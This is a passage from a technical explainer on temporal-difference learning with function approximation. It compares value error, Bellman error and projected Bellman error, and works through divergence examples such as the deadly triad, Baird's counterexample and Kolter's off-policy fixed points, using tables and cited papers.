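The fixed point's error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best fit. This factor is 2.29 for γ = 0.9, so the example, at 2.17, is close to the worst case. For γ = 0.99 it is 7.1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem has the looser factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In a footnote, they credit V. Papavassiliou with the tighter factor. If the class contains the true values, both the best fit and the fixed point have zero error. Otherwise the bound is relative to the best fit's error, so even a factor of 2 doesn't guarantee a good approximation when the features are too poor for a good fit.

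The theorem assumes that the chain of states does not cycle with a fixed period, but A and B do. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that they made this assumption only to simplify the exposition. Independence of the features is also less important than it looks. If two features are copies of each other, many settings of the weights give the same values, so *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) analyses convergence to a set of solutions instead of a single point.

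The size of the learning rate matters. Lee and Lim give a case with one state that leads to itself, a reward of 0, γ = 0.9 and a feature equal to 10. Each full round of backing up and projecting multiplies the weight by 0.9, so it shrinks to the correct value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each TD update multiplies the weight by −4, so it diverges even though both procedures have the same fixed point. The shrinking learning rate in the 1997 theorem rules out this divergence.

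A learner can also get closer to the best fit by observing more rewards before it bootstraps. TD(λ) methods blend targets that use one observed reward, two observed rewards and so on, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the longer targets count. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference version of the 1997 paper, gives the error factor as (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). This falls from 1/(1 − γ) at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1, where the target is the full return and the learner reaches the best fit. However, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that values of λ below 1 often speed up learning considerably in experiments.

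In the two-state loop, a target with exactly two observed rewards gives a fixed point of 3.05, the best fit. The agent is back where it started after two steps, so A's target bootstraps from A's estimate and B's from B's. The one-step fixed point was worse because each state's target used the other's estimate, and the function class gets the relative values of the two states wrong.

### Three things a learner could minimise

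TD learning with linear features in effect drives the projected Bellman error, the gap between V_w and ΠTV_w, to zero. Two alternative measures are the value error, which is the gap between V_w and V^π, and the Bellman error, which is the gap between V_w and TV_w without the projection. In the example, each has a different minimum. The errors in the table are root mean squares over the two states.

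| Quantity minimised | w | Value of A | Value of B | Value error | Bellman error | Projected Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | 3.05 | 3.05 | 6.11 | 1.33 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Projected Bellman error | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 2.89 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bellman error | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 4.11 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The true values are 4.74 and 5.26. Minimising the Bellman error gives the worst estimates, with a value error about three times that of the best fit. It keeps both values small, because when w is small, neither value can differ from its target by much more than the reward.

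Everyone agrees that the value error is the one that matters, but a learner can reduce it directly only by Monte Carlo estimation, which requires waiting for complete returns, and these are noisy. People disagree about which of the other two errors is the better substitute.

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, argued for minimizing the Bellman error. He showed that methods guaranteed to converge with a table of values can easily become unstable with function approximation, even when it is linear. His residual gradient algorithms follow the true gradient of the mean squared Bellman error, including the term that the semi-gradient drops. They are guaranteed to converge because they descend on a fixed objective. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that this guarantee of convergence to a local minimum also holds for nonlinear functions and off-policy data. Baird acknowledged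 that these algorithms can be very slow, as the earlier example of a single looping state suggested, so he also proposed a broader class of methods that combine residual gradient and semi-gradient updates.

The Bellman error is hard to minimize in practice because a learner usually sees only one successor of each state it visits. The error compares a state's value with the average target, but a single transition gives only one target. The average squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error's gradient requires two independent successors of the same state. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) calls this the double sampling problem and says that it made the Bellman error hard to use as an objective without a simulator.

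Ignoring the problem gives wrong values even in a table. Suppose state S leads to X or Y with equal probability, X ends the episode with reward 0, Y ends it with reward 2, and there is no discounting. The true values are 1 for S, 0 for X and 2 for Y. A learner that minimises the squared TD error over single transitions settles on 1, 0.5 and 1.5, because moving the values of X and Y towards each other reduces the variance of S's target. TD learning settles on the true values.

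Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, compared the two objectives without favouring either. He showed that the squared Bellman error is the squared projected Bellman error plus the squared size of the part of TV_w that lies outside the class. TD learning ignores this second part, which accounts for the entire Bellman error of 0.90 at the fixed point of the two-state loop. Scherrer also showed that the Bellman error bounds the value error, up to a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ), and that the TD fixed point has no similar guarantee when updates can be weighted arbitrarily. In one of his examples, where states are not updated in proportion to how often the policy visits them, the TD solution's error grows without bound as γ approaches 5/6, while the error from minimising the Bellman error stays bounded.

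His main argument on the other side generalises an example that Sutton and co-authors published in 2009. If the function class can express the values of some late states in a task exactly, but can only approximate those of the states that lead to them, TD learning gets the late states exactly right. Minimising the Bellman error makes the late states less accurate in order to reduce the mismatch at the early ones.

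The extreme case has only two states. An early state E leads to a late state L with no reward, and L ends the episode with a reward of 1. The function class can assign any value to L but always assigns 0 to E. TD learning gives L its correct value of 1, whereas minimising the Bellman error gives it 0.5, halfway between the reward after L and the wrong value of E. Scherrer points out that this could have dramatic consequences for control, because an agent chooses a move by comparing the values of the states ahead of it.

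Scherrer's simulations suggested that the TD solution is usually slightly better than the Bellman-error solution but occasionally very bad, and so worse on average. With on-policy weighting, the 1/√(1 − γ²) limit rules out the very bad cases, which removes much of the reason to prefer the Bellman error. Those cases remain possible off-policy, which is how a deep Q-network always learns from its replay buffer.

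### Restoring the policy's weighting

One response is to keep the TD fixed point and change the weighting. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. It computes a bootstrapped target for every recorded transition, fits a function to these targets by regression, and repeats. On average, each round applies a backup and then a projection with the weighting of the recorded data. The method resembles a DQN that trains to completion between refreshes of its target network, except that its targets use the evaluated policy's next action instead of the maximum over actions.

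Many analyses of this method assume Bellman completeness, which means that the backup of any function in the class is also in the class. Projection then leaves the backup unchanged, and the method converges as it does with a table. The assumption is hard to satisfy. In the two-state loop, the backup of (w, 2w) is (1.8w, 1 + 0.9w), which is in the class only when w is about 0.37. Adding functions to a class can also break completeness, because the class must then contain the backups of the new functions too.

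van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, keep the targets and the regression but weight each transition by how often the target policy would visit that state and action, relative to how often the data contain it. They define these visits by a process that starts in a state from the data, follows the target policy, and continues after each step with probability β. The resulting distribution is not quite the one that a further step leaves unchanged. But a further step raises the share of any state-action pair by at most a factor of 1/β. The argument of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy then goes through with a slightly weaker contraction factor, γ/√β, which is below 1 whenever β exceeds γ².

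With γ = β = 0.9 the factor is 0.95, and the fixed point's error is guaranteed to be at most about 19 times that of the best approximation in the class. A β nearer to 1 lowers both numbers but tends to make the weights more uneven, so that a few transitions can dominate the regression. The method also requires estimates of the weights and data that cover whatever the target policy does. The proof requires a convex class, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in it. Linear classes are convex, but ordinary neural networks of a fixed size are not.

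### Networks that learn their own features

Temporal-difference learning can diverge when the function class is nonlinear, even if updates are weighted by how often the policy visits each state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this with a task that has three states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. Their function class has one parameter, and its functions trace an outward spiral around zero. Each backup shrinks and rotates the current function, but the function on the spiral closest to the result is further from zero than the previous one, so the values grow forever. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way.

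Later convergence proofs for neural networks have tended to rely on keeping the network close to its random starting point, where it behaves almost like a linear function with fixed features. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, drop that restriction for a network with one hidden layer wide enough to be described by the distribution of its neurons' weights. Their training adds random noise to every update and penalizes large weights.

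If the target were fixed, the noisy training would settle on one distribution, the best penalised fit to that target. In TD learning the target moves with the network, so the convergence condition compares two quantities. The first, ρτ, is the speed at which training approaches the current best fit, where τ is the strength of the noise. The second, L_p, measures how strongly the fitting problem changes when the target changes. If ρτ exceeds L_p, the network converges exponentially fast to a unique fixed point, which is the best penalised fit to its own bootstrapped targets. The ratio L_p/(ρτ) has the same role as γ in the linear theorem.

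This fixed point is not the true value function, even if the network can express it. For on-policy data, Settai and colleagues show that the root-mean-square error is at most √(τD/(1 − γ)), where D measures how far a distribution of neurons that gives the exact values lies from the one that the noise and the penalty would produce on their own. The noise that makes training stable therefore also causes error, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) makes the bound looser for a far-sighted agent. The theorem shows one way a stable fixed point can arise, but it does not establish that a DQN has one, because a DQN has finite width and several layers, and its standard training adds no such noise.

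## Small Bellman error without accurate values

Minimising the Bellman error gave poor values in the two-state loop because the function class had a single weight. A large neural network can fit its bootstrapped targets almost exactly, but values that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation can still be far from right. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that this can happen even when the network can represent almost anything. They studied the values of a fixed policy π, which have a definite correct answer. Engineers therefore can't rely on small TD errors to show that values are accurate, though they can compute TD errors from recorded data and can seldom measure the value error.

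### Errors that cancel

Write Δ(s, a) for the value error, Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a), and ε(s, a) for the Bellman error, Q(s, a) minus its expected bootstrapped target. Both can be positive or negative. Substituting Q = Q^π + Δ into the Bellman error gives

ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + Δ(s, a) − E[ r + γQ^π(s′, a′) + γΔ(s′, a′) ]

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so Q^π(s, a) cancels E[ r + γQ^π(s′, a′) ]. This leaves

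ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

The Bellman error is the value error here minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. If both values are too high by similar amounts, most of the error disappears from the difference. With γ = 0.99, Fujimoto and colleagues compare three sets of wrong values:

| Learned values | Size of value error | Average size of Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| Every value 1 too high | 1 | 0.01 |
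| Each value 1 too high or 1 too low, at random | 1 | 1 |
| Every value 100 too high | 100 | 1 |

The first two sets are equally wrong, but their Bellman errors differ by a factor of a hundred. The last two have the same Bellman error, although one is a hundred times less accurate. Likewise, for the single looping state with a true value of 100, a guess of 500 has a target of 496, so a value error of 400 produces a Bellman error of only 4.

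Rearranging the identity gives Δ(s, a) = ε(s, a) + γ E[ Δ(s′, a′) ], which is a Bellman equation with ε in place of the reward. The value error is therefore the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors that the policy meets from then on:

Δ(s, a) = E[ ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + … ]

With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bellman error of 1 at every step adds up to a value error of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the errors alternate between 1 and −1, they add up to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the Bellman error has an average size of 1 over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, weighted by discounted frequency, the average size of the value error lies between these two extremes.

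If the Bellman error is zero at every state-action pair the policy can reach, the values are exactly right at those pairs. But if the error is small and nonzero, the largest possible value error is nearly two hundred times the smallest, and this ratio grows as γ approaches 1.

### Transitions that the data omit

The sum above includes every pair that the policy reaches, whereas a dataset usually contains only some of them. Suppose state s₀ leads to state s₁, there is only one action, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The data contain the transition from s₀ to s₁ but nothing that starts in s₁. Now choose any number C and set

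Q(s₀) = C and Q(s₁) = C/γ

If Q(s₀) = C and Q(s₁) = C/γ, the Bellman error on the data is C − γ(C/γ) = 0 for any C, while the value error at s₀ is C. The data give only one equation, Q(s₀) = 0 + γQ(s₁), for two unknown values. With an observed reward of 1, the equation would be Q(s₀) = 1 + γQ(s₁), which also has a solution for every Q(s₁). The reward fixes how the two values relate but not how large they are, so their learned level depends on the initial weights, the architecture and the training method.

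An accurate value can also have a large Bellman error. If Q(s₀) = 0 and Q(s₁) = −C/γ, the value of s₀, the state in the data, is exactly right, but its Bellman error is C.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove the general result. If the policy, starting from some pair in the data, can reach a pair that the data omit, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data. Off-policy data almost always have such gaps. When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, a noisy policy practically never takes exactly the action that π would take in s′, so nearly every target includes the value of an untried action. (In a DQN, the maximum can also pick out untried actions.)

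An earlier paper, *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used almost the same two-state example to criticise the other family of methods, those that repeatedly fit frozen targets. It pointed out that these methods may leave a large Bellman error on the data, while methods that minimise the error directly always reach zero in this example. It also acknowledged that the values would be arbitrary either way. The difference in Bellman error between the two families is therefore not evidence here about which has better values.

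### Three methods on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where a body such as a cheetah or a humanoid learns to run or walk. They evaluated policies from agents trained for three million steps with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The physics and the policies were deterministic, so every TD error was an exact Bellman error and the double sampling problem did not arise. To find the true value of a state and action, the team reset the simulator to that pair and ran the policy for 1,000 steps.

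They compared three ways of training a value network: Bellman residual minimisation (BRM), which adjusts both the current value and the next one; fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which uses a slowly updated target network; and Monte Carlo estimation.

With one million on-policy transitions, BRM had the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE and then Monte Carlo, but BRM usually had the highest value error. The mismatch persisted with 50,000 transitions, with ten times as much training, and with errors measured on the training data instead of new data. BRM's values were still usable, with an average error of at most 16% of the average true value.

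The team then collected data with noisier versions of the policy. At noise level n, the noisy policy took a uniformly random action with probability n and otherwise added Gaussian noise with standard deviation n to the original policy's action. The table gives the results for two of the tasks, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task | Noise | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
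|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

FQE had the higher Bellman error and the lower value error on all five tasks at all five noise levels. The comparison is somewhat biased in FQE's favor, because the team left out several HalfCheetah runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2 in which FQE diverged. They argued that this did not affect their conclusion, which was about the Bellman error and not about which method is better.

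Cancellation cannot explain BRM's worst results. On HalfCheetah at noise level 0.5, its mean squared Bellman error was 0.09, or a typical error of 0.3. If the Bellman error were at most 0.3 at every state-action pair the policy reaches, no value error could exceed 30. The average value error was about 690, half the average true value of 1,382, so the policy must reach pairs outside the data with much larger Bellman errors.

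On off-policy data, BRM's values were usually closer to the return of the noisy policy than to that of the policy being evaluated, and they tended towards 0. BRM also evaluated a much weaker policy, trained for only 300,000 steps. On the noisiest datasets, it gave this policy the same values as the expert policy, so its values there barely depended on the policy being evaluated.

To isolate cancellation, Fujimoto and colleagues trained on a single on-policy run of 1,000 transitions, with no relevant transition missing. On HalfCheetah, the ratio of average value error to average Bellman error was 57 for BRM, 12 for FQE and 1 for Monte Carlo. On Hopper, BRM's ratio was 77, out of a theoretical maximum of 100. BRM's value errors at neighbouring steps had the same sign and similar sizes, as the identity predicts.

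Among value functions trained with BRM, Bellman error did correlate with value error on on-policy data, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99. On data with noise level 0.1, the correlation was negative in every task, so functions with lower Bellman error tended to have less accurate values.

### Why fitted Q-evaluation does better

Fujimoto and colleagues found that FQE's own loss has nearly the same correlation with value error as the Bellman error does, so it is no better as a measure of accuracy. FQE's advantage comes from how the values change during training. As with a table, replacing a value with its exact target leaves an error of γ times the expected error at the next pair. The largest error in the data therefore shrinks if it is greater than γ times the largest expected error at the next pairs. This condition holds automatically when the next pairs are also in the data. When they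 are missing, it depends on how well the network generalises to them.

In the earlier example of two states with zero reward, suppose that γ = 0.9 and both values start at 10. FQE moves Q(s₀) to 9. With a table it would stop there, because no data change Q(s₁). But a network that represents the two states similarly also lowers Q(s₁) when it lowers Q(s₀). If the two values stayed equal, they would fall to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on towards the correct value of 0. BRM lowers Q(s₀) and raises Q(s₁) until Q(s₀) = γQ(s₁), and with a table it stops at 9.45 and 10.50. The Bellman error is then zero, but the value of s₀ has barely improved.

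However, FQE needs good generalisation during training, when the network's features may still be poor. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this makes bootstrapped methods unusually sensitive to their settings. Van der Laan and Kallus confirm that FQE has no general guarantee. In small test problems with a large mismatch between the data and the policy, ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged, while their reweighted version stayed stable. On a randomised pole-balancing task, where the weights had to be estimated from data, the reweighted version reduced the mean error over 50 datasets modestly, from 6.00 to 5.15, and was more accurate on 44 of them.

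### An error that data cannot reveal

Sutton and Barto raised an objection to the Bellman error that applies even with unlimited data. It arises when the learner sees only features of a state, so different states can look the same. Their example, which *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (2019) restates, compares two environments with no choice of actions.

In the first environment, state A always leads to B with a reward of 0. From B, the next step is equally likely to return to A with a reward of 1 or to stay in B with a reward of −1.

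The second environment has two states, B and B′, that look identical. A leads to B or B′ with equal probability and a reward of 0. B always leads to A with a reward of 1. B′ leads to B or B′ with equal probability and a reward of −1.

In both environments, the learner observes an A, then a run of Bs in which every reward is −1 except the last, which is 1, and then another A. A run of k Bs has probability 1/2^k in both, so no amount of data can distinguish the two environments. If every value is 0, the Bellman error in the first environment is zero, because the rewards after B average 0. In the second, the error has size 1 at B and at B′, and since the process spends a third of its time in each state, the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3.

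The values that minimise the error also differ. In the first environment they are 0 and 0. In the second, with γ = 0.9, they are about −0.33 for A and 0.17 for the shared value of B and B′. The low value for A is a compromise that reduces the error at B, whose target includes A's value. A learner cannot tell from the data which answer is right, so it cannot minimise the Bellman error without access to the hidden states. TD learning converges to 0 and 0 in both environments, because its fixed point depends only on what the learner observes.

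The value error also cannot be computed from such data, but fitting observed returns still finds the weights that minimise it. This works because the average squared gap between an estimate and the observed return equals the squared value error plus a variance that does not depend on the weights.

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, accept the objection and propose a replacement that a learner can compute, the Bellman risk. It compares a value with the average target over everything that looks the same to the learner, instead of a separate average for each hidden state. They also question whether minimizing value error is the right goal.

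Their example is a corridor of identical-looking squares, with no discounting. From the start, the agent can exit on the left for a reward of 1, or enter the corridor on the right at a cost of 1. With five squares, each move along the corridor costs 1 and leaving at the far end earns 5. Going right is worth 0, so the agent should go left. The true values of the squares are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the learner must give them all the same value because they look identical. Minimising the value error gives 3, and minimising the Bellman error gives 5. With either value, going right looks better than taking the reward of 1 on the left. Minimising the Bellman risk gives 1, the true value of the square where the agent enters, so the agent goes left.

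Eberhard and colleagues prove that the entry value always emerges if the agent enters each group of identical-looking states with the same probabilities, wherever it comes from. For such groups, the equation behind the Bellman risk is the projected Bellman equation, so acting on the TD fixed point can work better than acting on the most accurate values available.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly accepted the 2022 findings. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) treats it as well known that the Bellman error is a poor replacement for the value error. It instead weights each residual by a second function, the critic, and looks for values that keep the weighted average small for a whole class of critics. Because the residual is not squared, one observed successor per state is enough. However, weighting recorded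 transitions doesn't fill gaps in the data. In the two-state case, the only recorded TD error is zero for every C, so any weighted average of it is also zero.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a different fix, which keeps the squared error but uses a second function class to model the expected target. The guarantee for this method requires Bellman completeness.

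*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a weaker condition. It groups states by predicted value and checks whether the average target in each group equals the prediction. In the earlier loop between A and B, a constant value of 5 passes because the targets, 4.5 and 5.5, average to 5, although the true values are 4.74 and 5.26. The paper notes that its correction cannot recover distinctions between states that the original prediction has lost. Its analysis of value error also uses a coefficient that compares how often the policy reaches states with how often the data contain them. This coefficient is infinite if the policy reaches a state that the data omit.

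These results concern a policy fixed in advance. For an agent that is also learning which actions to take, *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the Bellman error was a poor guide to a good policy unless the data matched the states and actions an optimal policy would visit. An agent that has not yet found a good policy is unlikely to have such data.

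## The deadly triad and how values can grow without reward

Data that do not match the policy being valued can hide errors, and they can also make learned values grow without limit, even when every reward is zero. This can happen when a learner combines three things: function approximation, where an update for one state also changes the values of others; bootstrapping from its own estimates; and off-policy training, where the update weighting does not match the policy being valued. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their textbook, and a DQN has all three.

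### Two states and no reward

Van Hasselt and colleagues use an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, with two states and one weight, w, to explain the problem. The first state's learned value is w and the second's is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, which usually leads back to itself and otherwise ends the episode. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

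Suppose the learner updates only the first state. Its target is 0 + γ × 2w and its estimate is w, so the expected update is proportional to

2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 1/2, this has the same sign as w, so every update moves w further from the correct value of 0. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting size. The values keep growing in magnitude, and the starting weight alone determines their sign.

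Each update moves the estimate, w, toward the higher target, 1.8w. But the two states share the weight, so raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by 1.8, and the TD error grows along with w.

A target network only slows this down. If an older weight w⁻ supplies the target, w moves towards 1.8w⁻ and can't go past that until the next refresh. The refresh then copies the higher weight into the target, and w can grow by up to 80% again.

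### Removing one ingredient

On-policy training stops w from growing in this example by updating the second state often enough. If the episode ends after one in ten visits to the second state, an agent that follows the policy makes ten updates there, on average, for every update at the first state. The average target at the second state is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2w = 1.62w, which is below the estimate of 2w. Since the feature there is 2, each update is proportional to 2(1.62w − 2w) = −0.76w. Ten of these total −7.6w, while the update at the first state adds only 0.8w, so w shrinks to 0, as the on-policy guarantee for linear features requires. If the learner updated the two states equally often, the total would be 0.8w − 0.76w = 0.04w, and w would still grow slowly.

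Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is always 0. The update at the first state is proportional to −w, so a step size of 0.1 shrinks the weight by 10% each time. More generally, the targets don't depend on the weights, so training is ordinary regression and has a stable best fit however the updates are weighted.

A compromise is to bootstrap later. If the second state almost never ends the episode, a target with n observed rewards is γⁿ × 2w, and w shrinks once 2γⁿ is below 1. This takes seven rewards with γ = 0.9 but 69 with γ = 0.99.

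A table removes function approximation, so the two states have separate entries and updating the first leaves the second unchanged. If the second entry starts at 5 and the learner never updates it, the first entry settles at 4.5, which is wrong but does not grow. Some approximators are also safe. According to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), Gordon proposed in the 1990s to use only averagers, which compute each value as an average of other values. An average can never exceed its largest input, whereas the linear function in the example doubles w. According to the 2015 paper, the drawback is that averagers seem to require storing many of the training examples, which defeats the purpose of a compact function.

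Van Hasselt and colleagues also tried adding one learnable parameter u, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). With equal updates for both states, the values first grew rapidly as before, but then converged to 0. The two parameters can express any two different values, so this function class is almost as flexible as a table.

### Baird's counterexample

Learning can diverge even when the function class can express every possible value function, as it does in a task that Baird constructed. Murphy describes a version with two actions and seven states, six "upper" ones and a "bottom" one. The dashed action leads to a random upper state, and the solid action leads to the bottom state. All rewards are 0 and γ = 0.99. The estimated value of upper state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and that of the bottom state is w₇ + 2w₈. With eight weights for seven states, these formulas can produce any set of values,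 including the correct value of 0 for every state.

The policy being valued always takes the solid action. The agent that collects the data takes the dashed action six times in seven and the solid action otherwise, so it visits all seven states equally often. Only the steps with the solid action give information about the policy being valued, and they all end in the bottom state.

Suppose the bottom state's value starts higher than the others. Each update at an upper state then raises that state's value towards the bottom state's value. It also increases the shared weight w₈, which counts once in every upper value but twice in the bottom value. If all six upper states have the same TD error, one update at each raises every upper value by 10 units for every 12 it adds to the bottom value. After discounting, the targets rise by 11.88 units, more than the upper values do, so the gap widens.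 The weights diverge because updates at the bottom state do little to counter this. The target there is 99% of the state's own value, so the TD error is small.

The failure comes from how the weights link the states, combined with updating every state equally often, which would never happen if the agent followed the policy being valued. Lack of capacity and missing states don't explain it, because the learner has enough weights to represent the true values exactly and its updates cover every state. An agent that followed the solid policy would stay in the bottom state and gradually bring its value down to 0.

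In both examples the policy being evaluated stays fixed, but values can also diverge when the policy changes with them, as in Q-learning. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso constructed examples of divergence for several major algorithms, using a policy that is always greedy.

### The loop between A and B with uneven updates

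Adding rewards back in shows that off-policy weighting can also ruin values that converge. In the earlier loop, A leads to B with a reward of 0, B leads to A with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The learned values are w for A and 2w for B. Let d be the share of updates made at A. The expected update is then proportional to

d(1.8w − w) + 2(1 − d)(1 + 0.9w − 2w) = 2(1 − d) − (2.2 − 3d)w

Setting this to zero gives the fixed point

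w = 2(1 − d) / (2.2 − 3d)

The true values are 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B. The table compares the fixed point with the weight that best fits the true values under the same update weighting.

| Share of updates at A | Best-fit w | Fixed-point w | Value of A | Value of B | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.05 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.86 | Converges |
| 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | Converges |
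| 0.70 | 3.41 | 6 | 6 | 12 | Converges |
| 0.73 | 3.48 | 54 | 54 | 108 | Converges |
| 0.80 | 3.68 | −2 | −2 | −4 | Diverges |

The best fit hardly changes from row to row, while the fixed point rises from too low to far too high. When A gets 70% of the updates, B's value of 12 exceeds 10, the highest return possible with rewards of at most 1. At 73%, both values are many times too large, even though training converges to a solution of the projected Bellman equation.

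The denominator, 2.2 − 3d, measures how strongly an update pulls w back towards the fixed point. It reaches zero when d is about 0.733, and for larger d, updates move w away from the fixed point. At d = 0.8 the expected update is proportional to 0.4 + 0.2w, so a weight that starts at 0 grows forever. The only fixed point is −2, a negative value in a task with no negative rewards.

Whenever learning converges, the learned values still scale with the reward. But the ratio of value to reward depends on how the updates are weighted, and moving 3% of the updates from B to A can make the values nine times as large.

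A common precaution is to penalise large weights. In the loop, a penalty proportional to w adds a constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.1 raises the share at which the denominator reaches zero from 0.733 to 0.767. It also lowers the fixed point at equal shares from 1.43 to 1.25, which worsens values that were already too low.

The function class in this loop fits the true values badly, but Kolter shows in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that the learned values can be badly wrong even when the fit is nearly exact. His example has two states, each equally likely to come next from either state, with γ = 0.99. The true values are 1 and 1.05. The function class assigns the values w and 1.051w, so w = 1 is right to within 0.001. When the learner updates both states equally often, the fixed point is also almost exactly right. If the first state gets 71% of the updates, however, the learned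 values are about 3.7 and 3.9, and a slightly higher share can make the error arbitrarily large. Kolter concludes that convergence isn't enough for an off-policy algorithm, because the point it converges to may be arbitrarily bad.

Kolter also identified a safe set of update weightings, for which averaging a function's value over next states and then projecting back onto the class never enlarges the function. In this set, the fixed point's error is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times that of the best fit, where κ measures how far the weighting is from on-policy and equals 1 when they agree. Even when κ = 1, the factor is 199 for γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak, but it rules out unbounded errors. In the loop between A and B, the safe set contains every weighting that gives A at most two thirds of the updates. Kolter's algorithm changes the weighting of the recorded data just enough to bring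 it into the safe set, and in his simulations it could improve considerably on ordinary off-policy TD.

### How a network's updates spread

In a neural network, how much an update at one state changes another state's value depends on the current weights. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, describe this with a linear approximation that holds for small steps. If Q is the list of all action values and α is the step size, the expected update changes it to approximately

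Q + αKD(T\*Q − Q)

T\*Q is the Bellman optimality backup of Q, so T\*Q − Q is the list of expected TD errors. D contains the share ρ of updates that each state-action pair receives from the replay buffer. K, the neural tangent kernel, describes generalisation. Its entry K_ij is the inner product of the network's gradients at pairs i and j, and measures how far an update at j moves the value at i. The three parts of the triad thus appear as three factors multiplied together.

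Without K and D, this is the update for a table, which brings any two value functions closer together when α is between 0 and 1. With D added, it is still a contraction if every pair receives some updates and α is small enough. Pairs that never receive updates keep their initial values, which distort other targets, as with the omitted transitions earlier.

With K included, Achiam and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction towards Q\* if K stays constant and two conditions hold for every pair i:

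αK_ii ρ_i < 1

(1 + γ) Σ |K_ij| ρ_j ≤ (1 − γ) K_ii ρ_i

where the sum covers all other pairs j. The first condition prevents overshooting. The earlier single-state example with a feature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.5 violates it, because there αK_ii is 50. The second condition compares what a pair learns from its own updates with what it picks up from updates elsewhere. A pair's own update is sure to reduce the largest error only by a share of 1 − γ, because the target may be wrong by γ times that error. An update elsewhere can push the pair's value the wrong way by up to 1 + γ times the largest error. With γ = 0.99, the weighted spillover from all other pairs must therefore be at most about 0.5% of a pair's own effect.

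Hardly any network that generalises meets this condition, and Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive. Convergence does not require it either. In the loop between A and B, an update at A moves B's value by twice as much as A's. The condition holds for A only if A gets at least 97% of the updates, and for B only if A gets less than 10%, so no weighting satisfies both. Yet learning converges whenever A's share is below 73%. The analysis also leaves out that K and D change as a real network trains, and that the network may be unable to express Q\*. It is useful for locating the source of instability, which is strong generalisation between pairs.

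Achiam and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can arise when the buffer has no data for some actions. A network that generalises little leaves the values of these missing actions near their initial values, which makes other values inaccurate but not unbounded. A network that generalises strongly may raise the values of the missing actions whenever it raises those of the recorded actions. The values of the missing actions then enter the targets and raise those of the recorded actions further.

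Their remedy, Preconditioned Q-Networks, multiplies each batch's TD errors by the inverse of the part of K that covers the batch. To a first approximation, each value in the batch then moves only by its own error. Without a target network, the method performed near or above the best existing algorithms on standard simulated robot tasks. But it takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't correct for generalisation to pairs outside the batch.

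Off-policy training can also be stable without suppressing generalisation. Settai and colleagues' condition for stability is that training must approach the current best fit faster than the target moves. They extend it to off-policy soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that rewards the policy for staying random. The result applies to continuous-time training with exact averages, and does not yet cover discrete steps on sampled batches.

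### Following a true gradient

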